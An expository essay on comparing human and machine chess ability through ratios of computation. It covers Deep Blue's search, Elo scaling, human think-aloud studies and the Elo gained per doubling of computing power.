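# Comparing Human and Machine Intelligence by Ratios of Computation

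## What is being compared, and in what units

People often compare human and machine intelligence by counting or estimating a computational quantity for each and taking the ratio. The quantity may be chess positions examined per second, arithmetic operations per second, or hours of work. The ratios tend to be very large, and readers can easily mistake them for measures of how much more capable one side is than the other.

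The best-known example comes from chess. In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. A list on IBM's website, quoted on a Lancaster University page, credited Deep Blue with examining up to 200 million positions per second and Kasparov with up to three, a ratio of about 67 million to one. Both figures were maximums. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by the machine's designers, put the machine's average during the match at 126 million positions per second. But *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (APS News, 2002) repeated both maximums without the "up to", and they are usually quoted that way.

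The ratio shows very little about either player's ability. If a 67-million-to-one advantage carried over to playing strength, Kasparov would not have scored 2.5 points out of six. IBM did not treat the ratio as a measure of ability either, since the same list called Deep Blue less "intelligent" than even the stupidest human.

### Resource, rate and result

The claim conflates a resource, a rate and a result. The resource is what the player uses up to choose a move: time, energy, money, or a total number of operations. The rate is how fast some internal step repeats. The result is how good the chosen moves are, measured in chess by points scored.

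How much more Deep Blue used than Kasparov depends on which resource we measure. They had the same clock time, about three minutes a move. In that time, a machine examining 200 million positions per second gets through 36 billion, and a person examining three per second gets through 540. Their hardware was also far from equal, since Deep Blue ran on 30 general-purpose processors and 480 special chess chips.

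The rate depends on which step one counts. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives two rates for the same machine, 200 million positions per second and 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, a common measure of a computer's speed at arithmetic). Dividing the second by the first gives about 57 floating-point operations per position, but this ratio doesn't describe how the machine worked, because its chess chips scored the positions and the scores were integers.

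Counting the positions a person considers is even harder. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed positions to chess masters and had them describe their analysis aloud as they looked for a move. In the example reproduced in Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the master examined sixteen variations and a total of 44 positions. This count includes only what the player put into words, so it leaves out moves he dismissed at a glance, whereas a machine's count includes every position it generates. The count also depends on the task. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) reviews experiments in which players given very complex positions searched far more than in earlier studies, sometimes by a factor of ten.

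More search also does not reliably go with better play. In some of the studies that Chassy and Gobet review, grandmasters and international masters searched much less than ordinary masters, although the stronger players searched more on complex positions. In machines, search speed does not always rise in proportion to hardware. Campbell and colleagues compared a 24-chip version of Deep Blue with a single-chip version. The larger system was 18 times as fast in quiet positions but only about seven times as fast in positions full of forcing moves, because work on a branching search does not divide neatly among processors.

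### How a chess program chooses a move

Shannon defines a chess position as the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, and a few facts about past moves that affect what is legal, such as whether a king or rook has already moved. The player to move typically has about 30 legal moves. Each leads to a new position with about 30 replies, and so on, so the possible continuations form a tree with the present position at its root. A ply is one move by one side. The branching factor, b, is the average number of continuations followed from each position, and a tree d plies deep ends in about b^d positions, called leaves.

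These numbers grow quickly. Two plies give 900 leaves, which Shannon rounded to 10^3, and a game of forty moves by each side gives about 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

A program therefore searches some plies ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. The number is positive when White stands better. In Shannon's example, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each weakness, such as an isolated pawn, subtracts half a point, and each available legal move adds a tenth. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, and White has 35 legal moves to Black's 30. The position scores 5 − 3 − 1 + 0.5 = +1.5. Deep Blue's chips computed the same kind of sum over about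 8,000 features.

The program then works backwards from the leaves. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine leaves. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth the lowest of its three leaves. The three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the one worth +1. The same procedure works at any depth, and programmers call it minimax because one side maximises the score and the other minimises it.

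Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has examined all three replies to White's first move and calculated that the move is worth +1. The first reply it examines to the second move leads to −7. Black may have an even better reply, but White will not play the second move anyway because the first is worth more. The program can therefore skip the other two replies. If it also examines the −6 reply to the third move first, it will have evaluated five leaves instead of nine.

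This shortcut is alpha-beta pruning. The Chess Programming Wiki gives the number of leaves in the best case as b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1, where one exponent is rounded up and the other down if d is odd. For the small tree that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For a tree of six plies with 30 moves at each position, plain minimax evaluates 30^6, or 729 million, leaves, and alpha-beta at its best evaluates 53,999. At one microsecond per leaf, the time falls from about twelve minutes to a twentieth of a second. Alternatively, a program can search about twice as deep in the same time.

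The best case requires the program to try the best move first at every turn, but it cannot know in advance which move is best. With the worst ordering, alpha-beta saves no computation. Designers use rough rules to order the moves. Deep Blue's chips tried captures first, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones, and then the remaining moves in order of how central they were.

This kind of pruning discards only lines that cannot affect the decision, so the two six-ply programs choose equally good moves, even though the one without pruning examines 13,500 times as many positions. Judging them by positions examined would wrongly rate the program without pruning as much stronger.

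People also prune. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, remarked that alpha-beta characterises human play, but that early chess programmers, including Turing and Shannon, did not notice this (quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha Beta* page). A count of the positions a person considers therefore leaves out the many already discarded.

### What an Elo rating can and cannot express

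Chess organisations measure results on the Elo scale, which rates players by their scores against one another. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has the rating Rb, then A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

The formula works for any contest between two sides. In *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, applies it to an American football game between the Buffalo Bills, rated 1658, and the New England Patriots, rated 1398. The exponent is (1398 − 1658)/400 = −0.65, and 10^−0.65 is about 0.22, so the Bills' expected score is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. Each rating has meaning only within its own pool of competitors, and Regan points out that a rating of 1658 does not make the Bills equal to a chess player with the same rating.

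The calculation used only the 260-point difference between the two ratings. If we added 1,000 to every team's rating, the Bills would have 2658 and the Patriots 2398. The Bills' expected score would still be 0.82, but the ratio of the two ratings would fall from 1.19 to 1.11. If we instead subtracted 1,397 from every original rating, the Bills would have 261 points and the Patriots 1, again with the same expected score. "Twice the rating" therefore has no fixed meaning: a player rated 1000 expects to score about 95% against one rated 500, while a player rated 2800 expects about 99.97% against one rated 1400.

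FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls its rating scale "an arbitrary one". According to ChessMonitor's *2024 History of FIDE Ratings*, the federation made a one-time correction that gave every player below 2000 an extra 0.4 × (2000 − rating) points. A player at 1000 rose to 1400 without playing any better. The correction also shrank the differences between ratings, which adding 1,000 points to everyone would not have done. Players at 1000 and 1500 moved to 1400 and 1700, and the stronger player's expected score fell from 0.95 to 0.85. FIDE changed the predictions deliberately, because low ratings no longer matched how well people played.

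### Ratio scales and interval scales

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the general account of when one measurement can meaningfully be divided by another. He classified scales by what one can do to all the numbers at once without losing the information they carry. On a ratio scale, one may only multiply them by a constant, as in converting feet to inches. Such a scale has a true zero, and "twice as long" stays true in any unit. On an interval scale, one may also add a constant, because the zero is a convention. Stevens's example is temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Twenty degrees Celsius looks like twice ten, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

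Operations per second form a ratio scale. Zero means that no operations are performed, and counting per minute instead of per second multiplies every figure by 60 without changing the ratios between them. The ratio of 67 million to one is therefore legitimate, provided that a "position" means the same thing on both sides. Elo ratings form an interval scale, and many measures of ability fall short of even that. Stevens thought that intelligence tests gave ordinal scales, which fix only the order of the people tested, and that these were only meant to approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define what zero intelligence would mean.

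A candidate can get no questions right on a test, but what counts as a score of zero depends on which questions the test includes, and so do the ratios between scores. If one candidate answers 20 questions out of 50 correctly and another answers 10, the first has twice the score. Adding 50 easy questions that both can answer raises the scores to 70 and 60, so the first score is then only about 17% higher.

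The Elo formula does contain a ratio. A player's expected score divided by the opponent's is 10^((Ra − Rb)/400), so a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent. One could build a ratio scale from this, with zero for a player who never scores. Wright, in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, objects that Stevens confused the subject by using "ratio" for both additive and multiplicative relations, when a system of numbers can have both. So "ten times as strong" is acceptable as shorthand for the ratio of two players' expected scores against each other. It does not mean ten times the understanding of chess, and only experiments can show how it relates to ten times the search speed.

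### The equal-performance ratio

One form of comparison needs no scale of intelligence. Choose a task and a score, find how much of some resource each system needs to reach that score, and divide:

equal-performance ratio = (resource A needs to reach the score) / (resource B needs to reach the same score).

The resource has a true zero, so one amount of it can meaningfully be divided by another. The two performances only have to be judged equal in ability, which is the least demanding operation in Stevens's scheme. For example, the two six-ply programs choose equally good moves, but plain minimax has to examine 13,500 times as many positions.

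The match between Deep Blue and Kasparov gives a rougher equal-performance ratio. Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a gap of about 58 Elo points, and six games are too few to distinguish that from no gap. If one treats the two as equals, the 67 million becomes an equal-performance ratio in positions examined. It then no longer reflects well on the machine, because Deep Blue needed to examine tens of millions of positions for each one Kasparov examined in order to play about as well.

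The ratio holds only for the resource, task and score that define it. In clock time, the same match gives a ratio of one to one. The figure might also change with a different standard of play, or if it included preparation, which meant a lifetime of study for Kasparov and years of engineering for IBM. Equal performance also has to be shown by actual results. The Coding Horror blog post *Chess* suggested that a later program on far slower hardware could already be a match for Deep Blue, because it searched only the strongest lines, but conceded that it was unclear which would win. A ratio for these two programs can't be reported until they have played each other or common opponents.

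Sometimes one of the systems cannot reach the score with any amount of computation, and then the ratio does not exist. Shannon considered a chess program that picks its legal moves at random. He put its chance of winning a game against Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion, at about one in 10^75. Picking the moves a million times faster would not change that chance.

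## Positions per second and search depth: Deep Blue and Kasparov

Any conclusion about intelligence drawn from "200 million positions per second against three" depends on several assumptions. Deep Blue and Kasparov must both have chosen their moves by examining positions, and a position must be the same unit for both. The counts must also be related to ability, but people disagree about how. Some take examining more positions as a sign of greater ability, while others take reaching the same result with fewer positions as a sign of greater intelligence. To test these assumptions, we need to know what Deep Blue did with the positions it examined and how many a strong player examines.

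### How Deep Blue searched

Deep Blue divided its search among three layers of hardware. One of its 30 general-purpose processors, the master, searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the other processors. These searched a few plies further and passed the positions they reached to the chess chips, which usually searched the last four or five plies. Each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so 480 chips running continuously would have examined about a billion per second. The match average of 126 million was roughly an eighth of that. Campbell and colleagues put the efficiency of the full system at about 8% in positions with many forcing moves and 12% in quiet ones, and they identified the master processor as the bottleneck.

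Even within Deep Blue, some positions took more work to evaluate than others, but a count of positions per second weights them equally. A chip first made a fast evaluation in one clock cycle, based mainly on the values of the pieces and the squares they stood on. If this approximation was good enough, the chip stopped there. Otherwise it made a slow evaluation, scanning the board one column at a time for features such as king safety, trapped pieces and weak pawns.

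Deep Blue's search was also less uniform than the phrase "brute force" suggests. Deep Thought, an earlier machine from the same team, had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, and the designers saw that Valvo had searched significantly deeper than their program. They concluded that strong players can calculate further ahead than a uniform search could at any conceivable speed, so they designed Deep Blue to follow forcing lines, in which each threat leaves the opponent few sensible replies, far beyond its normal depth.

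It did this with a system of credits. A side earned credit along a line when, for example, its move was much better than every alternative, when it had only one legal move, or when it faced a serious threat. To detect threats, the program let one side pass and checked whether that side then lost quickly. The program counted credit in quarters of a ply, separately for White and Black. Once a side's credit rose above two plies, the program searched that line further, by one ply for a credit of 2.5 and by two for a credit of 3.25. The other side then gave up the same amount of credit, which helped keep the search from growing without end. A single forcing move usually did not extend the search, but a series of them extended it far along the line.

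In three minutes, Deep Blue reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies, meaning it followed every line that far except those that pruning showed to be irrelevant. It followed some forcing lines much further. Campbell and colleagues ran a small version of the machine on two positions from the 1997 match and estimated that a 12-ply search reached 30 to 40 plies in its longest lines.

Writers also give Deep Blue's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) and in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and the two figures differ by a factor of more than 200. IBM's figure of 11.38 billion FLOP/s comes to about 380 million for each general-purpose processor, or about three operations per tick of a 120-megahertz clock, which the processors could plausibly have reached on their own. The figure almost certainly leaves out the chess chips, because they scored positions in integers,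 so comparing it with an estimate of the brain's speed omits the hardware that did most of the chess. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that a general-purpose computer would need to run at 3 million MIPS, or three trillion instructions per second, to process chess moves as fast as the chips did. At 200 million positions per second, that allows 15,000 instructions per position, about two for each of the 8,000 features that the chips could recognise.

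### What the doubled speed bought

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue by 4 points to 2 in February 1996. That version had 216 chess chips and examined 50 to 100 million positions per second. The 1997 version, which beat Kasparov, had more than twice as many chips and examined close to 200 million positions per second in quiet positions. Its greater speed is an obvious possible explanation for the different result.

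Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata disagreed. They set out their reasons in one half of a two-part article, Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997). After pruning and selective extensions, they estimated, Deep Blue followed an average of perhaps four or five continuations from each position. With a branching factor of b, a machine that examines twice as many positions in the same time can search x plies deeper, where b^x = 2. This gives

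x = log 2 / log b,

which is 0.5 if b is 4 and 0.43 if b is 5. Doubling the speed bought half a ply at most. A whole extra ply would have required a machine four or five times as fast.

If Deep Blue and Kasparov had both searched evenly branching trees with the same branching factor b, their search depths would have been proportional to the logarithms of the numbers of positions they examined. IBM's figures give 36 billion positions for Deep Blue and 540 for Kasparov over three minutes, a ratio of about 67 million to one. Since log 36 billion / log 540 is about 3.9, Deep Blue would have searched about four times as deep, whatever the value of b. Anyone who wants to infer ability from the ratio must therefore first decide whether to count positions or plies.

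The branching factor also gives an estimate of how Deep Blue divided its computation. Its designers found that selective search typically reduced its full-width depth by two plies. With four or five continuations per position, searching two plies deeper multiplies the size of a search by 16 to 25. Deep Blue could therefore have searched every line to 12 plies with about a twentieth of its computation, and it used the rest to search selected lines more deeply.

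Simon and Munakata credited most of the improvement between the matches to chess knowledge. They pointed to a large book of openings, better evaluation of the positions at the end of each line, and an ability to recognise different kinds of position and weigh features accordingly. A bishop, for instance, may be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. As evidence, they noted that Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched the match all noticed a qualitative change in how the machine played.

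The designers' account fits this explanation. After the 1996 match, they judged the machine's searching ability acceptable, left the code for dividing the search among processors largely untouched, and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. It grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, and some of the new ones addressed specific problems from the 1996 games. But the time engineers spend on a component does not measure how much it contributes to the result.

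Games played by smaller versions of the machine give some further support. A version of the 1996 system with 24 chips scored 2.5 points out of 6 against three grandmasters. A small version of the 1997 system scored 3 out of 4 against two other grandmasters. Neither version had the full machine's hundreds of chips, so those chips cannot explain the better score. But the opponents were different, each new chip was about 25% faster than an old one, and there were only ten games in total.

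Kasparov's own play may have changed too. Yasser Seirawan, the grandmaster who wrote the other half of the 1997 article, thought that Kasparov had prepared poorly and did not understand Deep Blue's weaknesses. Deep Blue scored only 1.5 points more in 1997 than in 1996, and Kasparov's preparation could explain that gain as easily as the machine's knowledge could. Simon and Munakata's arithmetic shows that the extra speed added little search depth, but it doesn't establish what caused the win.

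### How many positions a strong player examines

Estimates of how many positions a human player examines per second still start from de Groot's think-aloud experiments. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) tabulates de Groot's results for one position. Five world-class grandmasters mentioned an average of 35 positions over 9.6 minutes, or 3.6 a minute. Five experts (strong players below master level) mentioned an average of 31 over 12.8 minutes, or 2.4 a minute. The two groups also searched to similar depths. But when Gobet scored the chosen moves from 0 to 5, the grandmasters averaged 4.8 and the experts 2.6.

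If that result is right, the number of positions a player examines is a poor indicator of ability. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) reports that the psychologist D. H. Holding disputed the result, arguing that such small groups could have hidden a real difference. He also thought the groups were too close in strength, since even de Groot's experts were far better than ordinary players.

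Gobet was able to check this with 48 Swiss players. They studied the same position for up to half an hour, and he divided them into four groups of twelve by rating:

| Group | Elo rating | Positions mentioned | Positions per minute | Average depth in plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2200–2450 | 58.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Experts | 2000–2200 | 58.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Class A | 1800–2000 | 56.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
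| Class B | 1600–1800 | 33.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

The groups did not differ significantly in the number of positions or the rate, partly because individuals varied so much. One master mentioned 177 positions, and one class A player mentioned four. But average depth increased with rating, by about 0.6 ply for every 200 points, which supports Holding's view about depth. The masters also considered fewer first moves, an average of 3.2 against 6.5 for the class A players.

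Gobet then asked how much of the difference in move quality came from search. Elo rating accounted for 29% of the variation in move quality, and still accounted for 18% after he removed the effects of search depth and the number of positions. Strong players evidently had some advantage that neither measure captured. In the protocol that Gobet printed in full, a player rated 2001 mentioned 52 positions in 13 minutes, more than de Groot's grandmasters averaged, but chose a move worth 1 out of 5.

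All these numbers come from a single position, and other positions give different results. In Pertti Saariluoma's study of tactical positions with a ten-minute limit, players rated around 2200 examined an average of 52 positions, while an international master and a grandmaster examined 23. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) found the opposite on very complex positions. They concluded in *Adaptive expert decision making* that earlier research had "vastly underestimated experts' search potential", and that experts switch between extensive search and rapid evaluation as the task requires.

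More recently, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's procedure in *Expertise in complex decision making*, testing six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five class A players on two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the other players, and everyone searched substantially faster than the players in earlier studies. The results still supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

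### The ratio with different human figures

These measurements make IBM's figure for Kasparov look high. Three positions per second is 180 a minute. Charness estimated that moderately skilled players generate about four moves a minute, and Gobet suggested that people can process perhaps eight positions a minute. Only two of his 48 players exceeded that rate. Thinking aloud may slow people down, and Kasparov was not among these players, but neither fact seems likely to explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

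Other writers estimate how much a player examines per move instead of per second. Simon and Munakata thought human players almost certainly never examine more than 1,000 branches before choosing a move, unless they are following known openings. De Groot found that even grandmasters seldom look at more than 100 continuations. His players could take as long as they liked, so 100 continuations in three minutes is a generous estimate. The table treats each estimate as if it were for a three-minute move and compares it with Deep Blue's average speed in the match and with the 200 million positions per second that IBM advertised.

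| Human estimate | Positions in three minutes | Ratio at 126 million per second | Ratio at 200 million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 branches per move | 1,000 | 23 million | 36 million |
| Three positions per second | 540 | 42 million | 67 million |
| 100 continuations per move | 100 | 227 million | 360 million |
| Eight positions per minute | 24 | 945 million | 1.5 billion |
| Four moves per minute | 12 | 1.9 billion | 3 billion |

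The ratio ranges from 23 million to 3 billion, a factor of about 130, and most of the spread comes from differing estimates of the human rate. Replacing IBM's three positions per second with Charness's four moves a minute raises the ratio 45-fold. Someone who equates positions with ability would then have to say that Deep Blue's superiority had grown 45-fold, and someone who equates economy with intelligence would have to say the same of Kasparov's, even though the moves they played in 1997 and the result had not changed.

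The human and machine counts also include different things. Gobet and Charness report studies in which 10 to 12% of the moves players considered were "null moves", in which the player imagines one side missing a turn. Null moves help players see threats, but they do not lead to positions that could arise in the game. Deep Blue also used null moves to look for threats, but most of its search consisted of legal sequences. Players also return repeatedly to lines they have already examined, which De Groot thought was partly to make up for the limits of memory. Deep Blue's processors stored many of their results in a table, so they could often avoid repeating work.

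### Full-width depth and selective depth

Comparing how far ahead the two players look is not clearly safer than comparing positions per second. Ferreira, who studied the relationship between search depth and playing strength, writes that the question of how deep a grandmaster thinks has "hardly a definite answer". Part of the difficulty is that a program's depth and a person's depth are usually different quantities.

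Deep Blue's 12.2 plies were a minimum. It examined every sequence of that length, however unlikely, except those that could not affect its choice. De Groot's grandmasters each considered only about four first moves, although a typical position offers about 30, so they did not complete even one ply by the full-width standard. The longest line each grandmaster followed averaged 6.8 plies, compared with 40 for Deep Blue, a ratio of about six to one.

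Selective search can go very deep with little computation. The deepest line in Gobet's study was 23 plies, and the player followed it in at most half an hour. With four or five continuations per position, Deep Blue at its usual speed would have needed between 18 and 200 years to search every line to that depth. But the player was only class A. Gobet suggested that the player went so deep because he could not judge the positions along the way, and stopped only when he reached an endgame simple enough to assess. In Gobet's view, an expert's problem is knowing when to stop searching. A player who can evaluate a position accurately has less need to look beyond it.

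In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated depth without relying on what players said. Chess is too complex for researchers to predict individual players' moves well, so they used a simpler game in which players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 10^16 possible unfinished positions.

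The researchers built a computer model that scores a position from simple patterns of pieces, explores the most promising continuations first and drops the unpromising ones. It skips some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. They adjusted the model to fit each player's moves and then measured how far ahead it searched. It correctly predicted about 41% of the moves that they had not used for the fitting.

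In one experiment, 30 people played over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. Their estimated planning depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session. The researchers attributed 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Depth also increased with experience among 1,000 people who played the game on a mobile app.

In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time they planned deeper, but they did not play significantly better. A possible explanation, based on the model, is that players with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit. Depth and playing strength both increased with practice, but only depth increased with thinking time, so greater depth does not by itself show that someone is playing better.

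The model estimated that people planned four to six moves ahead, which was more than the players reported, perhaps because people plan further ahead than they can describe. The model may also overestimate depth, since it often kept searching after its choice had settled. When the researchers made it stop once further search was unlikely to change the move, the estimates were lower but still increased with expertise. The results may not apply directly to chess. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, called the game studied relatively simple, and van Opheusden and colleagues expected specialised knowledge to matter more in chess, which has many features that beginners cannot easily discover.

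### What players recognise without searching

De Groot thought that strong players owed much of their advantage to what they saw before they began to search. He wrote that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Skilled players can also reconstruct a position from memory after seeing it for a few seconds. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that their advantage over weaker players almost disappeared with randomly placed pieces, so chess masters do not simply have better memories than other people.

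Chase and Simon explained the result with the theory of chunking. Through years of study, players learn to recognise familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, as single units. A chunk can bring to mind a promising move, a plan or an assessment of the position. Early simulations suggested that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of these patterns, and a later computer model needed at least 300,000 to reach grandmaster level. With this learned judgement, a fast assessment based on experience, a player can find a good move without examining any positions that a researcher could count.

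Recognition also happens too quickly for players to describe. Gobet and Charness report an experiment that tracked players' eyes as they chose a move. Within the first five fixations, which lasted about a quarter of a second each, experts were more likely than weaker players to look at the squares that mattered. Another experiment showed players part of a board on which two pieces might be attacking the king. A cue about which piece to look at helped weaker players respond faster but made no difference to experts, who seemed to take in both relations at once. A person thinking aloud can name only one move at a time, so the protocols record the step-by-step part of players' thinking and miss much of what happens in parallel.

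Grandmasters examine positions, but they have usually ruled out most of the legal moves by recognition before they start. We cannot correct the ratio by including this recognition in the human count, because nobody has shown how many positions one act of recognition equals.

Researchers have tried to find out how much chess players depend on recognition by giving them less time to search. Gobet and Simon looked at matches in which Kasparov played four to eight masters and grandmasters at once. He had much less time for each move than in a normal game, yet his median performance corresponded to a rating of 2682, placing him among the six or so best players in the world. Gobet and Simon took this as evidence that recognition matters more than search.

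Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst objected in 2003 that the study did not report how much his results varied. They analysed games from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters had less than 30 seconds per move on average, and compared them with normal games between the same players at about three minutes per move. They used a chess program to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one available. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in normal games, 6.85 in fast games, and 7.63 in equally fast games played without seeing the board. Chabris and Hearst considered the increase in faster games substantial and concluded that search was more important than Chase and Simon had claimed.

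Gobet's reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players had less than a sixth of the usual time, but their blunders increased by only 36.5%. At about 38 moves per player per game, that is a change from roughly one blunder every five games to one every four. Gobet argued that the increase would have been larger if these players depended mainly on search. He also pointed out that the program detected only gross errors, whereas top players often lose by accumulating small ones.

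Simon and Munakata's arithmetic weakens Gobet's argument. According to Gobet and Charness, a master narrows the choice to three or four plausible moves at each turn. If such a player examines a sixth as many positions, the search loses only 1.3 to 1.6 plies of depth, since log 6 / log 4 is 1.3 and log 6 / log 3 is 1.6. A player who depended entirely on search might therefore lose little by playing faster. Without a prediction of how many blunders a lost ply should cause, a small increase in blunders fits both explanations.

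Chabris and Hearst thought the dispute over which process dominates was "currently unresolvable and perhaps fruitless". Gobet was more hopeful, partly because computer scientists can independently vary a program's knowledge and how much it searches, and see how each affects its play.

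## How much playing strength extra computation buys

Programmers can give a chess program more computation, leave its chess knowledge unchanged, and measure how much stronger it becomes. Because each extra ply multiplies the number of positions, search depth grows only with the logarithm of the computation. If each ply also adds about the same number of rating points, the rating grows with the logarithm too:

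R = a + b log2(C).

R is the Elo rating, C is the computation per move, and b is the number of points each doubling of C adds. The constant a depends on the software and the rating scale's zero point. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the same relationship for fixed software.

b equals the points gained per ply divided by the number of doublings in computation that a ply requires. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) reported that each ply added about 200 points and, with alpha-beta pruning, multiplied the number of positions searched by about six. A sixfold increase is 2.58 doublings, so each doubling added 200/2.58, or about 77 points.

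If b is constant, a program gains as much from going from 1,000 to 2,000 positions a move as from going from one million to two million. Several people have tested this.

### Points per doubling

Ken Thompson ran the first well-known tests in the late 1970s and early 1980s on Belle, a chess machine he built at Bell Laboratories with Joe Condon. He had two copies of Belle play twenty games against each other, with one copy searching a ply deeper. The four-ply copy took 16 of the 20 points from the three-ply copy, which corresponds to a gap of 241 Elo points. The five-ply copy took 14.5 points from the four-ply copy, a gap of 168. Thompson then matched every depth from four to nine plies against every other. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) gives the average gain as 200 Elo points per extra ply.

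Thompson remembered gaining about 100 points for each doubling of speed in that period. But the gains shrank once Belle's rating passed about 2000, and the versions that searched deepest rated below the early trend. Each match had only twenty games, too few for him to measure how quickly the gains were shrinking.

Modern computers can play far more games. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, took Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, and matched it against a copy with half the thinking time. He then halved the time again, and continued for twelve halvings. A published rating of 3302 fixed the top of the scale. Grouping his steps gives a value of b for each range:

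| Positions per move | Rating | Average points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,100 | 1903 to 2716 | 271 |
| 34,100 to 136,500 | 2716 to 2977 | 131 |
| 136,500 to 1.1 million | 2977 to 3205 | 76 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

The individual steps are noisy, and three successive halvings in the middle of the range lowered playing strength by 67, 53 and 175 points. But noise cannot explain why b falls more than tenfold from the first row of the table to the last, so a straight line in log2(C) fits this program's strength only over a few doublings at a time.

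Other programs follow different curves. In a similar experiment with Houdini 3, doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 positions gained 303 points, while doubling from two million to four million gained 79. Stockfish 8 gained only 28 points from about the same last doubling. In measurements published on their *Useful data* page, the Stockfish developers found that a 20% difference in thinking time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 and 25 points to the much stronger Stockfish 15.

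The developers also measured a larger change, an eightfold increase in time. It added 218 points, or 73 per doubling, in games with one minute per side and a small increment per move, and about 393 points, or 131 per doubling, in ten-second games.

Draws account for some of the decline. In the one-minute test, the copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434. Frequent draws pull the score towards 50% and shrink the Elo gap, even when the weaker side almost never wins. Without the draws, the gap would be about 820 points instead of 218. Adam Hair tested the program Gaviota and reported in the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the gain per doubling falls much less if one leaves out the draws. In another discussion, *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos extrapolated data from the program Komodo to estimate that doubling its time would add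 nothing at a rating of 3700 to 3800, because it would draw every game against itself. The value of b therefore depends partly on how easily the weaker player can draw.

### Twenty-six doublings

IBM's ratio of 67 million positions to one is almost exactly 2^26, or 26 doublings. Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, quote an estimate from the Deep Blue team of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, which is 60 points per doubling. If the formula applied to Deep Blue and Kasparov, the gap between them would have been

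26 × 60 = 1,560 points.

At that gap, Kasparov's expected score is about 0.00013 per game, or one point in 7,900 games. He scored 2.5 points in six games, which corresponds to a gap of about 58 points. Even if b were 24 points per doubling, as in the last row of Hippke's table, the gap would be 624 points and Kasparov's expected score for the whole match would be 0.16 points. To get 58 points from 26 doublings, b would have to be about 2.

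The prediction fails because it ignores a. When a program plays a faster copy of itself, both copies have the same a, which cancels out. Deep Blue and Kasparov had different values, so the gap between them is

(a for Deep Blue − a for Kasparov) + 26b.

If b was 60 for both, Kasparov's a was about 1,500 points higher. That difference includes everything that made a position he examined worth more than one the machine examined: better judgement, better choice of lines, and the moves he rejected without anyone counting them. It also includes any error in IBM's figure of three positions per second. The match provides no evidence that b was the same for both players.

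The formula is more useful for comparing Deep Blue at different speeds. At 60 points per doubling, a gap of 58 points is about one doubling, so Kasparov scored about as well as we would expect Deep Blue to score at half speed, or some 63 million positions per second. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only six games. Machines did not overtake people in ratings until 2006, when the best machine rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list first passed the best human rating, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*.

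Deep Blue's designers had used the relationship between speed and rating to forecast results against people. In 1990, Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions per second and played at a level of about 2600. Hsu and colleagues predicted that a successor 1,000 times as fast would reach 3400, which they put 500 points above Kasparov's record. That is a gain of 800 points from about ten doublings of speed, or 80 per doubling. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in 1997, 168 times Deep Thought's speed, so at that rate it should have reached about 3190 and scored about five points out of six against Kasparov. It scored 3.5, even though its designers had also improved its evaluation function, which the forecast did not take into account.

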